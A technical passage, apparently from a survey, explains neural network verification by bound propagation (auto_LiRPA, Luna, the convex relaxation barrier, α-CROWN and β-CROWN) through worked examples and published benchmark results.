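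A residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output, shows why the coefficients have to be added up. Consider g(x) = x − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. Its true range is [−1, 0]. Bounding the two branches separately gives [−1, 1] for x and [−1, 0] for −ReLU(x), which add up to [−2, 1]. Back-substitution uses the upper line ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 instead. The direct branch contributes the coefficient 1 and the other branch −0.5, so

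g(x) ≥ 0.5x − 0.5 ≥ −1,

which is exact. For the upper bound, the lower line with slope 1 gives g(x) ≤ x − x = 0, which is exact too.

The order in which back-substitution processes nodes also matters. Suppose an unstable ReLU has an input z between −2 and 2, and its output h feeds two branches, which return the coefficients 1 and −0.5. Their sum is positive, so the algorithm replaces the ReLU with its lower line. If that line has slope 0, the lower bound on 0.5h is 0. If the algorithm handled the branches separately, it would use the lower line for the first and the upper line for the second, and the bound would fall to −1. To avoid this, auto_LiRPA counts how many later operations still have to send coefficients to a node, and processes the node only when the count reaches zero.

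Users don't have to write any of this themselves. In a tutorial example by Li and colleagues, a system's next state is x + 0.1·N(x), where N is a small network. The model's code computes this with an ordinary addition, and the library derives the bounds.

Xu and colleagues also applied the method to text. They allowed up to six words in a sentence to be replaced with synonyms, and minimised the final linear bound over these discrete choices with dynamic programming. On a normally trained transformer that classified 82.0% of sentences correctly, linear bounds certified 38.7% of all sentences, while IBP certified 0.6%.

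### Bounds with gradients

Because the bound is computed in PyTorch, PyTorch can also compute its derivative with respect to the network's weights or the slopes of the lower lines. *Fast and Complete* points out that GPUPoly, which is written in C++ and CUDA (Nvidia's language for programming GPUs), cannot compute these derivatives automatically.

Xu and colleagues trained networks using the derivatives with respect to the weights. Earlier methods bounded one margin per label and computed the worst-case loss from these margins. Xu and colleagues instead made the loss the last node of the graph, so A needs only one row per image, regardless of the number of labels. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs with 200 labels, the older approach ran out of memory on all four networks tested. With the loss in the graph, training took 2.9 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training. They also trained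 a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 labels, but could certify only 8.7% of the test images for pixel changes of 1/255.

### Luna

auto_LiRPA also supplies the bounds for α,β-CROWN and for NeuralSAT, another leading verifier. Programs in other languages have to start Python to use it, which takes time and complicates their design. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, therefore wrote a C++ version. Luna offers IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN, and still runs its tensor operations on PyTorch's underlying library.

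LeCates and Wu report that on the supported benchmarks of the 2025 competition, Luna's bounds were comparable to auto_LiRPA's or tighter, and Luna ran faster overall. The restriction to supported benchmarks matters because Luna covers far fewer operations than auto_LiRPA. It handles linear and convolutional layers, ReLU, sigmoid, addition, subtraction and some rearranging of data, but not the products of variables that transformers need. LeCates and Wu attribute part of the difference in bound quality to Luna's rule of processing a node only after it has received results from all branches. This is unlikely to explain much, because Xu and colleagues' 2020 algorithm has the same rule.

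### What fills the memory

Most of the coefficients come from bounding the hidden layers, which takes one row of coefficients per neuron. Two successive convolutional layers with 32 × 32 positions and 64 channels have 65,536 neurons each, so the full matrix of coefficients bounding one layer's neurons in terms of the other's has 65,536 × 65,536 entries. In single precision, the matrix for the lower bounds alone takes 17 GB, more than the 16 GB on the GPU Müller and colleagues used. They report that the PyTorch version of CROWN ran out of memory on most of their networks.

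The first remedy is to compute rows only for neurons that might be unstable. GPUPoly and Luna run IBP first and skip every neuron that IBP proves stable. The IBP bounds of such a neuron may be wider than CROWN's, but this doesn't matter because a stable ReLU needs no relaxation. With 1,000 unstable neurons, the matrix above shrinks from 17 GB to 0.26 GB. GPUPoly also checks the bounds again during back-substitution and drops a neuron's row as soon as the neuron is proved stable. If the remaining rows still don't fit in memory, it processes them in portions.

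A more drastic remedy is to use IBP for all hidden layers and back-substitution only for the output, a combination known as CROWN-IBP. Müller and colleagues compared it with GPUPoly, counting only images that the network classified correctly:

| Network and training | Neurons | Pixel change | Images | Proved, CROWN-IBP | Proved, GPUPoly | Median time, GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, normal | 3,010 | 8/255 | 9,844 | 0 | 7,291 | 9 ms |
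| MNIST, convolutional, normal | 88,000 | 8/255 | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 | 266 ms |
| MNIST, convolutional, trained with CROWN-IBP | 176,000 | 0.3 | 9,820 | 9,332 | 9,338 | 3 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, trained against PGD | 558,000 | 1/500 | 823 | 0 | 648 | 397 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, DiffAI | 558,000 | 8/255 | 372 | 138 | 268 | 17 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34, DiffAI | 967,000 | 8/255 | 356 | 126 | 229 | 35 ms |

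CROWN-IBP proved nothing on networks that had not been trained for certification. On the MNIST network trained with CROWN-IBP, it did almost as well as GPUPoly. The table also shows that GPUPoly's best-known result, 34.5 milliseconds on a network with almost a million neurons, depended on DiffAI training, which leaves few unstable neurons and so lets GPUPoly skip most of the work. On ResNet18, GPUPoly's median time was over 20,000 times as long when the network was trained against PGD as when it was trained with DiffAI.

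auto_LiRPA can also carry linear functions of the input forward through the network, as ReluVal did. This takes less computation than back-substitution when the network has few inputs, but the bounds can be looser. In Xu and colleagues' example of a small network with two hidden layers, the forward method gave a lower bound of −56, no better than IBP, while back-substitution gave −42.

### Dividing the work among several GPUs

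In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapted two techniques for training large models for use in auto_LiRPA. They tested both on two 48 GB GPUs.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the coefficients A among GPUs. Each GPU computes with its own part, and the GPUs add up their partial results. On a network with 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and about 4 GB of weights, peak memory per GPU fell from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks, back-substituting the hidden bounds would require communication at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin use IBP for hidden neurons inside the divided parts. The bounds remain sound but quickly lose precision as depth increases. With layers of 256 neurons, the bounds of a two-layer MNIST network matched those from one GPU to within rounding.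 With four layers they differed by up to 5.6, and with six layers by up to 792.

Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage of the weights, with each GPU keeping half of every weight matrix. The GPUs assemble a layer's full matrix just before they need it and delete it afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory per GPU fell from 14.8 GB to 9.8 GB for four layers of 8,192 neurons, and from 16.7 GB to 10.2 GB for eight layers of 4,096 neurons. It fell by less than half because each GPU still holds all of A. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give no running times, so it is unknown how much time the extra communication adds.

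Dividing the weights among GPUs saved almost no memory in branch and bound. On an MNIST network with 1.5 MB of weights, a batch of 4,096 subdomains needed 1,537 MB on one GPU and 1,541 MB on each of two. Nearly all of this memory held the adjustable slopes, since every subdomain has its own slope for each neuron and specification. A large CIFAR-100 network had about 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes, and dividing the weights also raised its peak memory slightly. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore propose dividing the slopes among the GPUs, or giving each GPU a share of the subdomains. The second option should need little communication between GPUs, because the bound for one subdomain doesn't depend on the bounds for the others.

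## Optimised slopes: α-CROWN and the limit set by linear programming (2019 to 2020)

Back-substitution leaves the slope α of the lower line free at each unstable neuron with a non-negative coefficient. Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly set this slope by a fixed rule. α-CROWN, published in 2020, searches for the slopes that give the highest bound. A year earlier, researchers had worked out the most such a search could gain.

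### The convex relaxation barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a family of verifiers, including IBP, DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's method, cannot give a tighter bound than the LP. Each of these verifiers encloses every ReLU separately in a convex region and bounds the lowest output that the regions allow.

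The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a ReLU, so every other method in the family uses a region that contains the triangle. Minimising over a larger set gives an equal or lower result. With the same pre-activation bounds, none of these methods can therefore give a higher bound than the LP bound, which is the minimum over the triangles. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

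Switching to the dual problem doesn't give a tighter bound. Salman and colleagues prove that the LP's dual has the same optimal value as the LP. They also consider a dual that Dvijotham and colleagues built in 2018 from the exact ReLU equations, and its best value is still the LP bound. This dual treats each ReLU separately and minimises a linear function of z and h over the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same minimum over that graph as over the smallest convex region containing it, which is the triangle used in the LP.

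### How far the LP bound is from the truth

The barrier would matter little if the LP bound were usually close to the true minimum. To test this, Salman and colleagues solved the LPs exactly, two for each hidden neuron, for its lower and upper bounds, and then one for each wrong label. The LPs within a layer don't depend on each other, so a cluster with 1,000 processor nodes could solve them in parallel. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time in total.

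The table below gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last two columns show the percentage of test images that each method failed to certify. The true share is the percentage of images that are misclassified as given or can be after an allowed pixel change. A mixed-integer solver computed this share with a one-hour limit, and only a range is known where the solver ran out of time.

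| Training | Pixel change | True share | LPs throughout | Wong and Kolter's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Against PGD | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Against PGD | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

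In the first three rows, solving all the LPs closed less than half of the gap between the formula and the true share. In the third row, at least 27% of the images are robust, yet no method in the family can certify them. The gap is much smaller for the networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, and at a pixel change of 0.3 the LPs are almost exact. But that network misclassifies 39.22% of the unmodified images.

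Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest pixel change that each method can certify. On MNIST networks with normal or PGD training, the certified change was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change at which a PGD attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10 networks, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. They could run this test on only ten images per dataset. Part of the gap may arise because PGD does not always find the smallest harmful change.

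### Gradient ascent on the slopes

Back-substitution can reach the LP bound if it uses the right slopes. As Wong and Kolter's derivation shows, the slopes are variables of the dual problem, so for fixed pre-activation bounds, the best slopes give the same value as an LP solver. *Fast and Complete* presents a way to look for them, which researchers now call α-CROWN:

1. Choose starting slopes, for example with CROWN's rule.
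2. Back-substitute and compute the minimum of the resulting linear function.
3. Compute the derivative of this minimum with respect to every slope.
4. Move each slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound. If a slope leaves the interval from 0 to 1, set it to the nearer end.
5. Return to step 2, and keep the highest bound found so far.

α-CROWN uses projected gradient ascent to look for the highest lower bound, the same kind of search that PGD performs on the input to look for the lowest output.

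The line αz lies on or below the ReLU for every α between 0 and 1, so every round of the search produces a valid bound and the verifier stays sound. The search can therefore stop at any time, and it needn't continue once the bound is positive. If a standard LP solver stops early, the value it has reached may still be above the minimum of the relaxation, so it isn't guaranteed to be a valid lower bound.

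Property B of the running example shows the gain. Back-substitution gave

fB ≥ (α1 + α2 − 1) x1 + (α1 − α2) x2 + 0.5.

Both inputs range over [−1, 1], so the lowest value of each term is minus the absolute value of its coefficient. The bound is therefore

0.5 − |α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|.

| α1 | α2 | Lower bound on fB |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
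| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Any two slopes between 0.25 and 0.75 prove the property, not only slopes of exactly 0.5, because the two absolute values add up to the larger of |2α1 − 1| and |2α2 − 1|.

Suppose the search starts from CROWN's slopes, α1 = α2 = 1. The linear bound is then 0.5 + x1, which reaches its minimum of −0.5 along the edge x1 = −1, for example at (−1, 0). In a network with one hidden layer, the derivative of this minimum with respect to a slope is the neuron's coefficient times its pre-activation at the lowest point. Both coefficients are 1 and both pre-activations are −1, so both slopes should fall. A flatter line is higher where z is negative. A step of size 0.3 takes the slopes to 0.7 and the minimum to 0.1, which proves the property. A step of size 1 would overshoot to α1 = α2 = 0, where the minimum is −0.5 again.

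Gradient ascent doesn't improve the bound for property A. The bound uses the upper lines of both activations, so the resulting expression, 0.5 − x1, doesn't contain α and every derivative with respect to α is zero.

### Optimising the slopes behind the pre-activation bounds

In deeper networks, gradient ascent can give tighter bounds than the LP that a verifier would normally solve. That LP treats the pre-activation bounds as fixed numbers, usually computed by back-substitution with fixed slopes. α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes used to compute these bounds. Better slopes narrow the pre-activation intervals, which shrinks the triangle relaxations.

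A second hidden layer on the running example illustrates this. Let z4 = h1 + h2 and h4 = ReLU(z4), let the layer pass h3 on unchanged, and let the output be

fC = h3 − h4 + 1.5.

Since h1 + h2 equals x1 plus the larger of |x1| and |x2|, fC is 2.5 minus the larger of |x1| and |x2|. Its true minimum is 1.5.

A verifier first has to bound z4. As before, back-substitution gives an upper bound of 3. The lower bound is −2a, where a is the larger of the slopes α1 and α2. CROWN's rule sets both slopes to 1, so the verifier takes z4 to lie between −2 and 3 and considers the neuron unstable. The upper line of h4 is then 0.6 z4 + 1.2, and

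fC ≥ (x1 + 1) − 0.6 (x1 + 2) − 1.2 + 1.5 = 0.4 x1 + 0.1 ≥ −0.3.

An LP solver with the same pre-activation bounds also gets −0.3. The final back-substitution has no free slope left, because all the unstable neurons take their upper lines. But if the verifier lowers the two slopes behind the bound on z4 to 0, it finds z4 ≥ 0. The neuron is now stable, h4 = z4, and

fC ≥ (x1 + 1) − (x1 + 2) + 1.5 = 0.5,

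which proves the property. An LP can't make this adjustment while it runs. If l and u were variables instead of fixed numbers, the constraints would no longer be linear, as *Fast and Complete* points out.

The joint problem is harder to solve. For values of a between 0 and 1, the bound on fC is 6/(3 + 2a) − 1.5, which gives 0.5, 0 and −0.3 at a = 0, 0.5 and 1. The bound is not concave in a, because its value at the midpoint is below 0.1, the average of its values at the two ends. Maximising it is therefore a non-convex problem, and in general gradient ascent can get stuck at a local maximum below the best value. In this example the bound rises steadily as a falls, so gradient ascent still reaches the best value.

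If the optimisation gets stuck on poor slopes, the output bound is looser but still valid. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give valid pre-activation bounds, which give valid lines for the next layer, and these lines give a valid bound on the output.

A larger example in *Fast and Complete* shows the same pattern. With fixed slopes, back-substitution gave a much looser bound than an LP built from the same pre-activation bounds. Gradient ascent on all the slopes quickly gave a tighter bound than that LP. A new LP built from the improved pre-activation bounds gave a bound only slightly tighter than α-CROWN's.

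Each hidden neuron can have its own set of slopes for its lower bound and another for its upper bound, and both can differ from the slopes used for the output. With six hidden layers of 1,000 unstable neurons each, this makes 30 million slopes. In their later work on β-CROWN, Wang and colleagues let all the neurons in a layer share the same sets, which reduces the number to 30,000. Sharing makes the bounds somewhat looser, since the best slopes for one neuron may be poor for another.

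α-CROWN can exceed the bound from an LP with fixed pre-activation bounds, but it doesn't get past the convex relaxation barrier. In their experiment, Salman and colleagues also solved LPs to bound the hidden neurons. This procedure gives the tightest pre-activation bounds that the triangle relaxation allows, so α-CROWN can match it but not beat it. On the deeper example, the procedure would also find z4 ≥ 0 and return the same bound as α-CROWN, 0.5, which is 1 below the true minimum.

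### Ways past the barrier

To get a tighter bound without splitting, a verifier has to use information that the triangles leave out. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* still relaxes one neuron at a time, but it relaxes the ReLU together with the linear function that feeds it. The triangle relates h1 only to the sum z1 = x1 + x2, while this relaxation relates h1 to x1 and x2 individually.

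This is enough to prove property A. Since x1 is at most 1, z1 is at most 1 + x2, which is never negative on the square. Hence h1 ≤ 1 + x2, and by the same reasoning h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so fA ≥ 0.5, which is the true minimum. The LP's bound was too loose because it allowed h1 = h2 = 1.5 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where the new inequalities limit both activations to 1. A neuron with many inputs has very many such inequalities, so a verifier needs a routine for finding the useful ones.

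Other methods relax several ReLUs together, or replace the linear constraints with semidefinite ones, which describe products of variables. α,β-CROWN later added cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that can link several neurons. The additional precision takes time. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues on an MNIST network of size 5 × 100, CROWN certified 16.0% of 1,000 images at 0.7 seconds per image, while PRIMA, which relaxes groups of ReLUs, certified 51.0% at 159 seconds per image.

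The alternative is to keep the triangle relaxation and split the verification problem into subproblems. Salman and colleagues had already suggested combining relaxation with branch and bound in this way, and α-CROWN was fast enough to make it practical.

### α-CROWN in branch and bound

The verifier in *Fast and Complete* takes 100 gradient steps for the first bound and up to 10 for each batch of subdomains. It stops early if the bound becomes positive or no longer improves. The experiments used three CIFAR-10 networks called Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (3,756). For each property, a verifier had one hour to determine whether a given wrong label could replace the correct one. The properties for Base were divided into three groups by how long BaBSR had taken to solve them.

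Besides BaBSR, the comparison included two stronger verifiers. GNN-online also solves LPs but uses a trained neural network to choose the splits. BDD+ computes its bounds on a GPU with a different dual method, which splits the problem into layers and needs many iterations. The average times in seconds were:

| Properties | BaBSR | GNN-online | BDD+ | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 | 207 | 15.7 | 11.9 |
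| Base, medium | 1,335 | 638 | 51.9 | 42.0 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 | 1,255 | 628 | 634 |
| Wide | 3,326 | 1,642 | 511 | 375 |
| Deep | 2,855 | 1,846 | 230 | 81.6 |

On Deep, BaBSR timed out on 54.0% of the properties and α-CROWN on 1.6%. *Fast and Complete* claims a speed-up of up to three times over the best existing verifiers in its introduction, but up to five times in its conclusion. The table supports the smaller figure if the comparison is with BDD+. α-CROWN was 2.8 times as fast as BDD+ on Deep, 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast on Wide and the easier Base properties, and no faster on the hard Base properties. The gain over the LP-based verifiers was far larger.

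A further test separated the effect of better slopes from that of processing subdomains in batches. The numbers show how many times as fast as BaBSR each version was:

| Version | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches, fixed slopes | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Optimised slopes, no batches | 5.6 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Both | 44 | 32 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 35 |

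With fixed slopes, the verifier was slightly slower than the LP-based BaBSR, even when a GPU processed hundreds of subdomains at once. The bounds were so loose that the search tree grew faster than the GPU could process it. Optimising the slopes made the verifier faster even when it processed one subdomain at a time, and batching multiplied the gain. The verifier was also clearly faster than BaBSR on a single processor core without a GPU.

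Tighter relaxations remained competitive. Wang and colleagues collected results for 100 properties on each network, including results from a GPU verifier that relaxes each ReLU together with its linear layer. On Base, this verifier took 382 seconds on average and timed out on 7% of the properties, compared with 695 seconds and 17% for the verifier from *Fast and Complete*. On Deep, it was slower, at 190 seconds compared with 106. On some networks, it is therefore better to spend more time on each subdomain and visit fewer of them.

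### Why the method still needed a linear program

When branch and bound fixes the sign of a ReLU's input z, α-CROWN replaces the ReLU with 0 or z. But it still minimises the final linear function over the whole input box, including inputs that violate the split constraint, so it can't detect when two splits contradict each other.

*Fast and Complete* proves with a very small network that this can make the search incomplete. Two neurons receive the same input x between −1 and 1, so z1 = z2 = x. With a constant of 0.5 added to match the form f(x) > 0, the output is

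f = 0.5 + h1 − h2.

The activations are always equal, so f is always 0.5. After splitting both neurons, α-CROWN computes these bounds:

| Subdomain | f becomes | Lower bound | Contains any input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| z1 < 0, z2 < 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| z1 < 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 0.5 − x | −0.5 | No |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 < 0 | 0.5 + x | −0.5 | No |

The last two subdomains are empty, but α-CROWN can't verify them, and no ReLUs are left to split. An LP that includes the split constraints rules them out immediately, because no x is both negative and non-negative.

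In this example, the order of the splits determines whether the verifier needs an LP, but a complete method can't rely on a fortunate order. If the verifier splits only z2, α-CROWN proves the property without an LP. For z2 ≥ 0, it sets the slope of h1 to 1 and x cancels, and for z2 < 0, it sets the slope to 0. The bound is 0.5 in both cases. The tree for property A also closes without LPs, because the linear bounds of its three leaves are positive on the whole square.

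A second theorem in *Fast and Complete* states that the search becomes complete if an LP detects every empty subdomain in which all ReLUs have a fixed sign. The proof assumes that back-substitution is exact in the remaining subdomains. This assumption fails for property B in the subdomain with z1 < 0 and z2 < 0, which contains inputs but where back-substitution still gives −0.5. The verifier avoids this problem because its LPs also compute a new lower bound under the split constraints.

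To keep the number of LPs small, the verifier solves them only when the list of open subdomains reaches 12,000 or when back-substitution stops making progress. If an LP closes a subdomain, the verifier then tries an LP on the parent it was split from. If the parent closes too, the verifier removes all the subdomains below it from the list.

The LPs can still take up much of the time on hard properties. Each LP took 0.17 seconds on Bunel and colleagues' smaller MNIST network, and at that rate a single processor core would need 34 minutes to solve a full list of 12,000. In 2021, the multipliers of β-CROWN made these LPs unnecessary.

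## Split constraints inside the bound: β-CROWN (2021)

After a neuron is split, its ReLU is linear in each subdomain, and every input at which z has the wrong sign is excluded. α-CROWN uses the linearity but not the exclusion. β-CROWN, published by Wang and colleagues in 2021, uses both. It includes each split constraint in back-substitution with a multiplier β.

### What back-substitution loses after a split

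Take property B and split z1. In the subdomain with z1 ≥ 0, h1 equals x1 + x2 exactly. The stable neuron gives h3 = x1 + 1 as before, and h2 takes its lower line α2(x1 − x2). Together,

fB ≥ α2 x1 + (1 − α2) x2 + 0.5.

The two coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1, so the minimum over the square is −0.5 for every slope α2. The bound reaches this minimum at (−1, −1), which is outside the subdomain because z1 = −2 there.

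Now subtract β(x1 + x2) for some β ≥ 0. Inside the subdomain x1 + x2 is never negative, so the subtraction can only lower the expression, which therefore remains a valid lower bound there:

fB ≥ (α2 − β) x1 + (1 − α2 − β) x2 + 0.5.

With α2 = β = 1/2, both inputs cancel and the bound is 0.5, the true minimum.

In the other subdomain z1 < 0, so h1 = 0 and

fB ≥ (α2 − 1) x1 − α2 x2 + 0.5.

The minimum is again −0.5 for every slope, and the bound reaches it at (1, 1), where z1 = 2. Since z1 is now negative inside the subdomain, we add β(x1 + x2) instead of subtracting it. The coefficients become α2 + β − 1 and β − α2. Setting α2 = β = 1/2 again gives a bound of 0.5.

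α-CROWN already proves property B on the whole square with both slopes at 1/2, so the proof doesn't need this split, but the example shows what β does. Without β, a split can make the bound worse, and in this example it drops from 0.5 to −0.5 in both halves. Before the split, the slope α1 could set the coefficient of z1 to anything between 0 and 1, and 1/2 was best. The split fixes the coefficient at 1 in one half and at 0 in the other. The multiplier changes these values to 1 − β and β, so β = 1/2 restores the coefficient to 1/2. A verifier without β could keep the parent's bound, which is valid in both halves, but then the split would not improve the bound.

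Wang and colleagues introduce the problem with the same pair of neurons. They note that bound propagation can enclose x + y between −2 and 2 but can't use a split constraint such as x − y ≥ 0. The constraint doesn't narrow this interval, because x + y still reaches 2 at (1, 1) and −2 at (−1, −1). Recomputing the pre-activation bounds after the split would therefore not help with property B, so the constraint has to enter the linear bound itself.

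### The derivation, layer by layer

Back-substitution keeps a row of coefficients A and a constant d, and goes through the hidden layers from last to first. β-CROWN adds one step per layer:

1. **Replace the ReLUs** as before, but treat a split neuron as stable. Its slope is 1 if the constraint is z ≥ 0 and 0 if it is z < 0.
2. **Add the multipliers.** For each split neuron j, subtract β_j from its coefficient if the constraint is z_j ≥ 0, and add β_j if it is z_j < 0.
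3. **Replace the linear layer** as before.

Wang and colleagues record the signs in a diagonal matrix S(i) for each layer i. Its entry for neuron j is −1 if the split is z_j ≥ 0, +1 if it is z_j < 0, and 0 if the neuron is not split. Let D(i) be the diagonal matrix of slopes and A(i) the coefficients of the activations h(i). The recursion starts from A(L−1) = W(L) and continues with

A(i−1) = (A(i) D(i) + β(i)ᵀ S(i)) W(i).

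The only difference from CROWN is the term β(i)ᵀ S(i). If every multiplier β is 0, the result is CROWN's bound with the split ReLUs made linear. For fixed multipliers, computation scales with network size as it does in CROWN. A multiplier from a later layer passes through the earlier ReLUs like any other coefficient and can change which of their two lines the sign rule selects.

The new term is a Lagrange multiplier term, the standard way of moving a constraint into the function to be minimised. Suppose that the ReLU step has produced the lower bound Az + d. Its minimum under the split constraints on this layer equals

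min over x of max over β ≥ 0 of (Az + d + βᵀSz),

where x no longer has to satisfy those constraints. If x does satisfy them, no entry of Sz is positive, so β = 0 is the best choice and the extra term disappears. If x violates one, the corresponding entry is positive, and raising its β makes the expression as large as we like. The outer minimum therefore never settles on such an x.

In this form β would depend on x, which back-substitution can't handle. Wang and colleagues therefore swap the minimum and the maximum. Write F(x, β) for the expression in brackets. For any particular x′ and β′,

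min over x of F(x, β′) ≤ F(x′, β′) ≤ max over β of F(x′, β).

The left side is thus never larger than the right, whichever x′ and β′ we choose, so the swapped version is equal to the original or lower. This is weak duality. After the swap, β is a fixed vector while back-substitution continues to the next layer, where the same argument applies. At the input, what remains is

min of f over the subdomain ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of min over the box of (A(0) x + d).

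For a box with centre x0 that extends ε in each direction, the inner minimum has the usual formula. Writing the dependence on β explicitly gives

g(α, β) = (a + Pβ)·x0 + q·β + c − ε‖a + Pβ‖₁.

Here a and c are the coefficients and the constant without multipliers. The matrix P and the vector q describe how the pre-activations of the split neurons depend on the input, with the signs from S. All four can depend on the slopes. In the first subdomain of property B, a = (α2, 1 − α2), c = 0.5, P is the column (−1, −1) and q = 0, so

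g = 0.5 − |α2 − β| − |1 − α2 − β|.

Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, because each multiplier only adds a term that is zero or negative inside the subdomain. A negative β would add a positive term there and could make the bound false. The optimiser therefore resets any negative multiplier to 0.

Wang and colleagues take 20 steps with Adam, a version of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each variable. The learning rate, which scales these steps, starts at 0.1 for α and 0.05 for β and falls by 2% per step. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, the library still uses 0.05 and the 2% reduction by default for β. It optimises β only if the user requests it, which is sensible because people also use the library without branch and bound.

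### The same bound from the linear program

In the subdomain of property B with z1 ≥ 0, an LP solver would minimise x2 + h2 + 0.5 subject to

h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x1 − x2, x1 + x2 ≥ 0,

together with the limits of the square and the upper line of h2, which doesn't matter here. Half of the first inequality plus half of the second gives h2 ≥ (x1 − x2)/2. The objective is therefore at least (x1 + x2)/2 + 0.5, and half of the third inequality shows that this is at least 0.5. The LP bound is 0.5, and the weights used to prove it are the values α2 = 1/2 and β = 1/2 from before.

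Wang and colleagues prove that this correspondence is general. The dual of the LP has one non-negative variable for each inequality. The variable of a split constraint is β. An unstable ReLU has two lower inequalities, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, and if their dual variables are μ and γ, the slope is

α = γ/(μ + γ).

Here α is the share of the weight that falls on h ≥ z. With these substitutions, the dual objective equals g(α, β). Since an LP and its dual have the same optimal value, the best α and β give the LP bound with split constraints, provided that both methods use the same fixed pre-activation bounds. Wong and Kolter's dual network is the special case without splits.

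A split can therefore never make the optimal bound worse. A child's LP has all of its parent's constraints and at least one more, so its minimum is equal or higher. The drop from 0.5 to −0.5 on property B can't happen once β is optimised.

*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) derives the same objective from a different Lagrangian formulation. The derivation starts with a multiplier for every stable neuron, but only the split neurons need one, because the sign constraint on a neuron that was already stable excludes no inputs. A subdomain 20 splits deep therefore has 20 multipliers, while a network such as Base, with 3,172 ReLUs, can have thousands of slopes.

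Like α-CROWN, β-CROWN can in principle go beyond this LP by also optimising the pre-activation bounds. These bounds then have their own multipliers as well as slopes, so a split can tighten the bounds of later layers too. In experiments, though, Wang and colleagues found it too slow to repeat this for every subdomain. They optimised the pre-activation bounds once, before the first split, and afterwards updated only the interval of the neuron being split. So inside the search tree, β-CROWN can do no better than the LP with these fixed bounds, and may not reach it in 20 steps. On most of their networks, the looser bounds were worth accepting because the verifier could visit many more subdomains.

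### Empty subdomains

*Fast and Complete* needed LPs mainly to find subdomains whose split constraints contradict each other. β-CROWN detects such a contradiction from the size of the bound.

Take the two-neuron network from the preceding section, f = 0.5 + h1 − h2 with x between −1 and 1, and change the second neuron to z2 = x − 0.5. The subdomain with z1 < 0 and z2 ≥ 0 is empty, since x can't be below 0 and above 0.5 at once. There f becomes 1 − x, and with multipliers the bound is the minimum of

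1 + 0.5 β2 + (β1 − β2 − 1) x.

If β1 = β2 + 1, the x terms cancel and the lower bound becomes 1 + 0.5 β2, which grows without limit as β2 rises. At β2 = 2, for instance, the bound is 2, although f never exceeds 1 in the box. This is possible only if no input in the box satisfies the split constraints.

This happens because the constraints x ≤ 0 and 0.5 − x ≤ 0 add up to the false statement 0.5 ≤ 0, so increasing both multipliers by 1 raises the bound by 0.5. Duality theory guarantees that multipliers producing such a false statement exist whenever an LP's constraints contradict each other. The dual here is always feasible, so it has no upper limit when the subdomain is empty. A verifier proving f > 0 doesn't have to detect the contradiction, because it discards any subdomain as soon as the bound is positive.

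In the original version of the network, with z1 = z2 = x, the bound does not go to infinity. Multipliers can't distinguish z1 < 0 from z1 ≤ 0, and x = 0 satisfies both z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≥ 0. The bound in that subdomain is

0.5 − |β1 − β2 − 1|,

which rises from −0.5 without multipliers to at most 0.5. That is still enough to discard the subdomain. Treating < as ≤ does no harm, because a ReLU gives 0 at z = 0 on either side of the split. The extra points are real inputs with correct outputs.

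### Completeness and the limited number of steps

Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete for ReLU networks. Soundness follows from the validity of each subdomain's bound. For completeness, they consider a subdomain in which every unstable neuron has been split. The LP is exact there, as before, and there are no slopes left to choose. The function g now depends only on β and is concave, which means that it has no local maxima below the global one. Its maximum is the exact minimum of f over the subdomain. This settles the case that plain back-substitution got wrong for property B. With z1 < 0 and z2 < 0, the bound is

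0.5 − |β1 + β2 − 1| − |β1 − β2|,

and β1 = β2 = 1/2 gives 0.5 instead of −0.5.

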